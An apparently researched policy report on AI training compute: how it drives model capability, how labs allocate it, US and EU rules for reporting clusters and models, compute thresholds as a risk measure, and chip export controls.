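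Comparing Meta's three Llama 3.1 models isolates the effect of training compute on this score fairly well. Meta trained all three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameter counts. The scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute, relative to the smallest | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 | 125.5 |
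| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 129.0 |

Using about 50 times as much compute raised the score by 14 points. Most of the gain came from the first step, although each score has a margin of error of several points. The test also puts the largest model at a slight disadvantage, because a developer would normally train a larger model on more data.

### Where the growth in training compute came from

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, with a 90% interval from 3.6 to 4.9. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI puts the growth at about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also separated the growth since 2018 into three parts, using the models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out:

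| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | About 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | About 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | About 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. The factors' product is 3.6, which is lower than the direct estimate of 4.2 because some models lack data for one or more factors.

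Larger and faster clusters therefore account for about two thirds of the growth in training compute. The other third comes from longer training runs, but runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer who starts later can use newer chips and better methods, so very long runs become wasteful. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year.

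Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but only by taking a larger share of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used in frontier runs grows 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows 2.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their use only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

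Until early 2025, cluster size did not tightly limit individual training runs. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest final training runs. xAI probably came closer to the limit with Grok 4, which would have taken all 200,000 chips of Colossus 1 about ten weeks to train, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

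### Better models from smaller runs

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026, but it did not set a record on the Capabilities Index. When xAI released it in July 2025, it scored 146.9, slightly below OpenAI's o3-pro at 147.5. A month later, GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, though it calls both estimates speculative.

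GPT-5 probably also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The analysis illustrates the saving with round numbers:

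| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have needed more experiments, time and training tasks, and competitors were pressuring the company to release something soon.

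The saving may be temporary, because by one estimate developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from $2 million, they would reach $200 million in eight months, as much as the pre-training budget in the example. Any further increase would require much larger total spending. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Training compute explains only part of recent progress. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than the original GPT-4 from March 2023, with about 3.3 times the estimated training compute. At the rate of improvement seen across the Llama 3.1 models, that much extra compute would add about four points. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from better methods, better data and the extra computing that reasoning models do when they answer.

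According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a change that roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

#### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Published estimates range from about threefold to more than sixteenfold a year, and compute's share of overall progress depends on which is right. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined effect equals a 12.6-fold increase in compute, and compute growth accounts for 57% of it on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows sixteenfold, that share falls to 34%.

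The choice of models to compare explains some of the disagreement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scored 149.7 with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. It almost matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of the compute, which is roughly a fifteenfold efficiency gain per year. But another company had already reached that result. A follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover and can train on answers from the leader's model, so efficiency may improve faster for followers than for leaders.

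Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, about five points below the record. The record rises by about 14 points a year, so that gap equals about four months. But GLM-5.2, released a month earlier by the Chinese company Z.ai, was more than ten points behind, or about nine months at the same rate.

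Models small enough for a home computer lag further behind, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models a consumer graphics card could run trailed the frontier by a year or less. A very large cluster therefore seems to matter more for reaching a capability first than for keeping it from others.

### How developers divide their compute

Most research computing does not go into the final training run, the one that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

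| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million (late 2024 to late 2025) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's figures come from press reports and estimates of what its final runs cost, while the two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares. The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

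A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others' work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, as does Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Developers also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research compute, they used about 5% of the company's total.

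This weakens the case for judging a developer by its largest cluster. Most experiments are much smaller than a final training run, and many can run side by side without a fast network across the whole site. A company with several medium-sized sites can do this work about as well as one with a single very large site. A developer's total compute may therefore matter more than the size of any one cluster.

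### Comparing the largest sites with the best models

If single-site size set the pace of AI capabilities, the developer using the largest site should often set the next capabilities record. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on the Capabilities Index. The table lists these models alongside Epoch AI's list of sites that have held the record for size.

| Record model | Developer | Release | Largest site at the time | Site's user | Match |
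|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | No |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Mar 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | No |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | No |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | No |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | No |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | No |
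| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | No |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | No |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | No |

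Only one of the 13 matches. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, but xAI was using it when these models came out. Neither company set any of the first five records, so attributing the cluster to xAI does not change the count.

Developers train models some time before they release them, so the largest site a few months earlier may be a better comparison. Using the largest site three months before each release gives two matches out of the 12 models that the list covers. Using a six-month delay gives one match out of 11.

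Small errors in the site estimates could change these results. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e and New Carlisle at 690,000. That gap is well within the margin of error, and if New Carlisle was the larger site, Claude Fable 5 would also count as a match.

A match would not prove much either. The list does not show which model a company trained at which site, how much of a shared site each user had, or whether the chips were training models or answering questions. GPT-4.5 and several Gemini models were trained at more than one site. The lead on the index also changes too often for release dates to follow construction closely. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports 17 changes since February 2024 and a median time at the top of about seven weeks.

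Total compute fits the record better. These are Epoch AI's median estimates of what each developer was using in December 2025, beside its number of index records:

| Developer | Compute in use | Records, Sep 2024 to Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100e | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100e | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | 1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100e | 0 |
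| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 H100e | 0 |

The two rankings agree, but five companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. OpenAI's count also includes five "Pro" models, which use extra computing to answer each question.

A successful model can also lead to larger clusters, because it brings in money for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. By the third quarter, it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. SpaceXAI had built some of the world's largest sites without setting a record.

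### Whether compute would limit automated research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they could do most of it, a company could have the equivalent of many thousands of extra researchers. Progress might then speed up enormously, or the AI systems might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

People who expect compute to be the limit on AI progress argue that ideas are worth little until someone tests them. If each experiment needs 1,000 chips for a month, a company with 100,000 chips can run only 100 at a time, whether it has 500 researchers or five million. OpenAI's spending supports this view, since about 90% of its research compute spending in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI also believes that a shortage of compute for experiments was one reason OpenAI did not take GPT-5's post-training further.

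The opposing argument is that researchers can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they make training three times as efficient, the same 100,000 chips can run 300 equally informative experiments instead of 100, and one of those may lead to the next saving. Better researchers would also choose more promising experiments and stop failing ones sooner. Some improvements are faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Engineers need plenty of hardware to measure the speedup, but they do not need a full training run to check that the model learns equally well.

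The two sides disagree mainly about whether results from small experiments hold for large models. If they do, automated researchers could make a lot of progress on a fixed number of chips. If the most valuable improvements show up only near frontier scale, each test becomes more expensive as models grow. In the DiLoCo tests, for example, settings predicted from small models may not have suited the largest one.

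The dispute is hard to settle from past progress because compute and research effort grew together. OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so nobody has seen how much progress its researchers would have made with only their original chips. Both sides could also be right at different times. Automated researchers might quickly find the efficiency gains that small experiments can reveal, then slow down when further progress needs large experiments.

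### The runs of 2026

There is no public estimate of the training compute used for any closed frontier model released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The figure of four to five times a year for growth in training compute is therefore based on older models, and outsiders cannot tell whether that growth has continued.

The clusters were large enough for training compute to keep growing. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would mean a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. At 30% utilisation, a site with 760,000 H100e could complete that run in about 64 days with 8-bit numbers, or about 128 days with 16-bit numbers. But a developer could instead have used the same chips for thousands of experiments or for inference.

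Only a few runs of this size are possible, because each would occupy one of the world's largest sites, or the same capacity spread across several sites, for two months or more.

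## Why governments want to know about clusters, and what the law makes owners report

Few sites can host a record-size training run, so a government that knows who owns and uses them can narrow down where one might take place. Hardly any laws require owners to report this information. For about a year, the United States required owners to report large clusters, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of the relevant laws now in force apply to AI models or to electricity use.

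### The case for tracking computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that four properties make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

- **Detectability:** large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power.
- **Excludability:** chips are physical goods, so a government or a seller can keep them from a buyer. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold.
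- **Quantifiability:** owners can measure and report how much computing power they have, and others can verify it.
- **A concentrated supply chain:** a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the lithography machines that manufacturing depends on.

According to the paper, these properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

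Epoch AI's site surveys give limited support to the claim about detectability, because they cover only about half of the world's AI computing capacity and satellite images can't show who is using the chips. A site's owner knows its chips and customers, so a reporting duty could supply the information outsiders find hardest to get.

### Four reasons to want the information

**National security.** Governments want to know whether their own armed forces will have access to powerful AI, and whether rivals will. A record of who owns and rents large clusters would also help with export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole the US Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November 2026.

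**Safety oversight.** Before the public can use a model, a regulator may want to know what the model can do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Tracking clusters gives earlier warning than tracking models, because the chips have to be in place before training starts.

Officials who want to attract AI companies or build public clusters need to know how much computing capacity exists. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, published by govinfo, listed economic competitiveness as an aim alongside national security. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, also set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

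**Energy.** Grid operators need to forecast demand, and voters worry about their bills. In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

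Each of these aims requires different information. A safety regulator needs to know what model a developer is training, while export officials need the names of owners and customers. A grid operator needs to know how much power a site will draw and how suddenly that can change, but has little reason to ask what the chips are calculating.

### The only direct US rule on clusters

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any cluster that met three conditions:

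1. Its machines were together in a single data centre.
2. A network of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines.
3. Its theoretical maximum capacity was 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Developers also had to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. By September it had initial answers from major AI developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce proposes new reporting requirement for advanced AI developers*. The law treats such answers as confidential.

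#### The 2024 proposal

On 9 September 2024, the department proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular reports (Mayer Brown, 2024). The Federal Register (2024) published the full text two days later. The proposal kept the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. When calculating operations per second, owners would have to exclude the doubled speeds that chips reach with sparsity and count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

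A company would have had to notify the department every quarter of any cluster or training run above the limits, including those it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

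The department expected the rule to apply to "between zero and 15 companies" and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is a small burden for firms that spend billions of dollars on chips.

The proposal covered clusters less than its title suggests. It required questions on four topics: training activities, control of a model's parameters, safety tests, and other safety or security concerns. It did not list a cluster's location or capacity, which the executive order required owners to report, though the department could have added questions.

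The department mostly gave defence reasons, because its power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act. It argued that military suppliers would need advanced models, and that the government had to know how many US companies could develop them. It also wanted to know whether those models were reliable, whether adversaries could steal them, and whether they could help someone build weapons.

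#### Revocation

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as not finalised in mid-November 2024. Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a later president could order a similar survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

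### What 10²⁰ operations per second means

The number of chips needed to reach the limit is

**10²⁰ ÷ peak operations per second of one chip**

The result depends on which number format the owner uses for peak speed. The GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has about 2.5 times the H100's peak at 8 bits, and its peak doubles at 4 bits.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 chips | 50,500 chips | No 4-bit mode |
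| GB200 (Blackwell) | About 40,000 chips | About 20,000 chips | About 10,000 chips |

Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify a number format. The proposal did not either. The phrase "for training AI" suggests that the limit refers to the formats developers train with, which for most frontier runs now means 8 bits. If training moved to 4 bits, half as many chips would reach the limit without any change in the law.

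When the department wrote its proposal, the choice of number format could have decided whether the rule applied to any cluster. The largest site in Epoch AI's records in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100e. Its capacity was 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, well over the limit, but only about 0.8 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits, which is under it. It was therefore reasonable for the estimate to start at zero companies.

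The largest sites now exceed the limit whichever number format is used. Colossus 2, at 1,475,000 H100e, is about 29 times the limit at 8 bits and 15 times at 16. The format can still decide whether a medium-sized cluster exceeds the limit, and regulators could easily remove this ambiguity by naming one. American export controls multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so an H100 gets almost exactly the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

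#### Clusters below the limit

The order's limit for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, was too high to cover every cluster that could train a reportable model. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that limit would take 29 days to carry out the 10²⁶ operations that made a model reportable, and a cluster a third of that size could do it in about 90 days. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,384 H100s. At 16-bit precision, that cluster had a sixth of the capacity set in the order.

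#### Links and distant sites

The wording also leaves unclear whether link speed means the speed of a cable, a chip or a server. OpenAI's largest GB200 clusters split each 800 Gbit/s port into eight links of 100 Gbit/s that go to different switches. One of the world's largest training networks would therefore easily qualify if the rule counted the total for each chip, but might not if it counted each link separately, because no link is over 100 Gbit/s, let alone 300. The department presumably meant the total, but the rule should make this explicit because it carries penalties for failing to report.

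The order left a larger gap by counting only clusters housed in a single data centre. A company with capacity for 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at each of two linked sites would have had nothing to report, even if it trained one model across both.

Removing that requirement, as the proposal did, closes only part of the gap. One channel of a dedicated fibre link can carry 800 Gbit/s, which exceeds the proposed minimum, but lawyers could still dispute whether a cable between two states counts as "data center networking". In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo needed only 34 Gbit/s between sites, about a ninth of that minimum.

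A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by asking each company to report its total AI computing capacity, broken down by site, and the links between sites. This would require more paperwork but leave much less open to interpretation.

#### Owners and their customers

Under the proposal, whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster would have had to report it, and whoever developed a model would have had to report the model. For Stargate Abilene, Oracle would have reported the cluster and OpenAI the model, and officials would have had to match the two reports themselves. The proposal applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. It would not have covered a site in Abu Dhabi that belongs to G42, even if the site had an American customer.

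A California bill, SB 1047, would have required the operator of a large cluster to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a powerful model on it, according to LegiPlex's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Laws that apply to models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025 to any such model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets them out article by article.

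A cluster at the old American limit could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. The European rule therefore applies to models from many clusters that would have been too small for the American rule, but it does not require anyone to register a cluster.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both also have a higher category for large developers, based on revenue. In California, the qualifying revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in the Assembly. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

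The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, also starts at 10²⁶ operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The bill has three levels of duty:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
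|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register; publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Give a licensed verification body continuing access |

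The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds that the commerce secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would act on information about the model, and the summary mentions no requirement for companies to list their clusters.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can train. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, from June, applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, objected that the draft would not cover a laboratory that trained frontier models with money from rich investors but had no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a laboratory at its lowest level, which has no revenue test. The laboratory would still avoid registration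 and audits, however much it spent on chips, because the higher levels require revenue as well as spending.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, measures computing in dollars. It covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At an assumed $2 per hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. This is fairly close to the 10²⁶ in the other laws. The equivalent limit in FLOP rises automatically as computing gets cheaper.

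By early December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and there were two new rival bills. Congress had not passed any of the three. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating clusters. It would let the department's AI centre require companies to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing power. To enforce a limit on computing power, officials would need to know how much each company had. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

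### Reports on energy and the environment

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires each data centre with at least 500 kW of IT power to report every year on its energy and water use, among other things. 500 kW would run fewer than 250 GB200 chips at the power per chip of Colossus 2's first cluster. The reports therefore cover many ordinary data centres, and they do not show whether a site's chips can work together on a single training run.

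In June 2026, US Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán proposed a bill that would require AI data centres to file yearly environmental reports. It would apply above 50 MW of peak load or rated capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 version would have left reporting voluntary. The new bill covers both training and inference sites, whether they are single facilities or part of a "connected group". The Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information, and could fine operators whose reports were more than six months late.

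By coincidence, 50 MW is close to the computing limit in the 2023 order. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, a site of that size has 36 to 42 MW of IT power. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that is 42,000 to 49,000 H100e, just under the 50,500 needed to reach the order's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits. An environmental law could produce a public list of roughly the sites that the Biden administration wanted to know about. The list would not show which companies were renting the chips or what they were training.

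The two limits would soon cover different sites. Computing per watt has grown by about a third each year, so a 50 MW site built in three years might have well over twice the computing power of one built today. Newer sites would therefore reach a limit in operations per second at a much lower power than today's sites do.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Limit | What officials learn about |
|---|---|---|---|
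| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10²⁰ operations per second; 10²⁶ operations for models | Clusters and models |
| Commerce proposal | Never took effect | Same, with faster links | Clusters and models |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue | Models and their developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue | Models and their developers |
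| FRONTIER Act | Pending | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Models and their developers |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | 500 kW of IT power | Energy and water use |
| Beyer and Barragán's bill | Pending | 50 MW | Environmental effects of AI sites |

### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

Limits based on training compute are useful only if models above them are more likely to be dangerous. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, disputes that they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which she thinks makes fixed limits shortsighted.

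Recent models give her objection a good deal of support. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below the limit in California's law, while the lower-scoring Grok 4 is well above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nearly matched GPT-5, is just under even the European limit, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These are outsiders' estimates and could easily be wrong by enough to move a model across a limit. But if they are roughly right, a developer can now build a model about as capable as the best of mid-2025 without triggering the EU's presumption, though the European Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds.

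*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes other ways for a capable model to stay under a compute limit. A developer can train it on the answers of a larger model, or fine-tune an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. The developer can also let a model use more compute each time it answers a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make compute limits fail altogether, because a model below the limit might then match one above it. Extra inference compute helps only up to a point. According to the paper, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much. But a rule that accounts for inference compute is hard to write, since the limit would depend on how people used the model.

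#### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, and should rely on tests of the model itself to decide what a developer must do. Compute suits this purpose because it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide to risk, but they can be run only once the model exists.

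*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute limits should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The consequences of a mistake also matter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if a harmless model exceeds the limit, having only to register it places little burden on its developer. A ban or a licence requirement based on compute alone would be much harder to defend.

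This is a good answer to the complaint that a limit catches harmless models, but it deals less well with dangerous models below the limit, because nobody looks more closely at a model that the first filter misses. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency improvements to erode the limits gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro came less than nine months after GPT-5, and lawmakers usually take longer than that to act.

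Their 2024 advice to count only pre-training is also out of date. They recommended this because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the FRONTIER Act's broader count, which includes it, now looks better.

#### Which way to move the limit

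A fixed limit will apply to more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10²⁶, with the number growing faster each year. Regulators might then want to raise the limits to keep their workload manageable. But training is also becoming more efficient, and this is a reason to lower the limits, because the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Heim and Koessler therefore consider it an open question whether the limits should go up or down.

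Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the limit at least every two years but could only raise it. If small training runs began to produce dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

A limit on clusters is less vulnerable to some of these problems. As Heim and Koessler point out, it applies to possessing hardware that can run models as well as train them. A company that used vast amounts of inference to get more out of a small model would still need the chips, and its cluster would still count. More efficient training would weaken a cluster limit too, since a smaller cluster could then produce the same model. But a cluster limit suits a government that mainly wants early warning, because the owner has to order the chips and secure the power long before training begins.

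## Export controls on chips and on clusters rented abroad

A government that controls sales of advanced chips can limit who builds large clusters. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the American rules also apply to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

### What a licence covers

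The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. A seller may need a licence to export a chip or a server that contains one, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or use within a country. BIS can refuse a licence or grant it with conditions.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

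**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 at 8 bits has a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. A second test divides TPP by the chip's area, so that manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by selling many smaller chips.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that also had very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. BIS dropped the link test in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The new rule also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China.

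TPP can be added up across chips. Dividing a shipment's total TPP by 15,832, the TPP of one H100, gives its approximate size in H100-equivalents, and so the largest cluster the buyer could build with it. The actual cluster may be much smaller, because the buyer also needs power and a fast network and may spread the chips over many sites.

### Country caps and the H200

In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its "AI diffusion rule". Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips without limit. The US would normally refuse exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the US government.

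The default allocation is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country. The data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia alone had an estimated 280,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, more than five times as many. Some approved operators could have exceeded the default, but the rule would have restricted building on this scale.

In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The older controls on China stayed in place.

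In December 2025, the Trump administration loosened those controls too, agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the rule also ties the volume of these exports to sales to US customers, and that President Trump attached a 25% fee.

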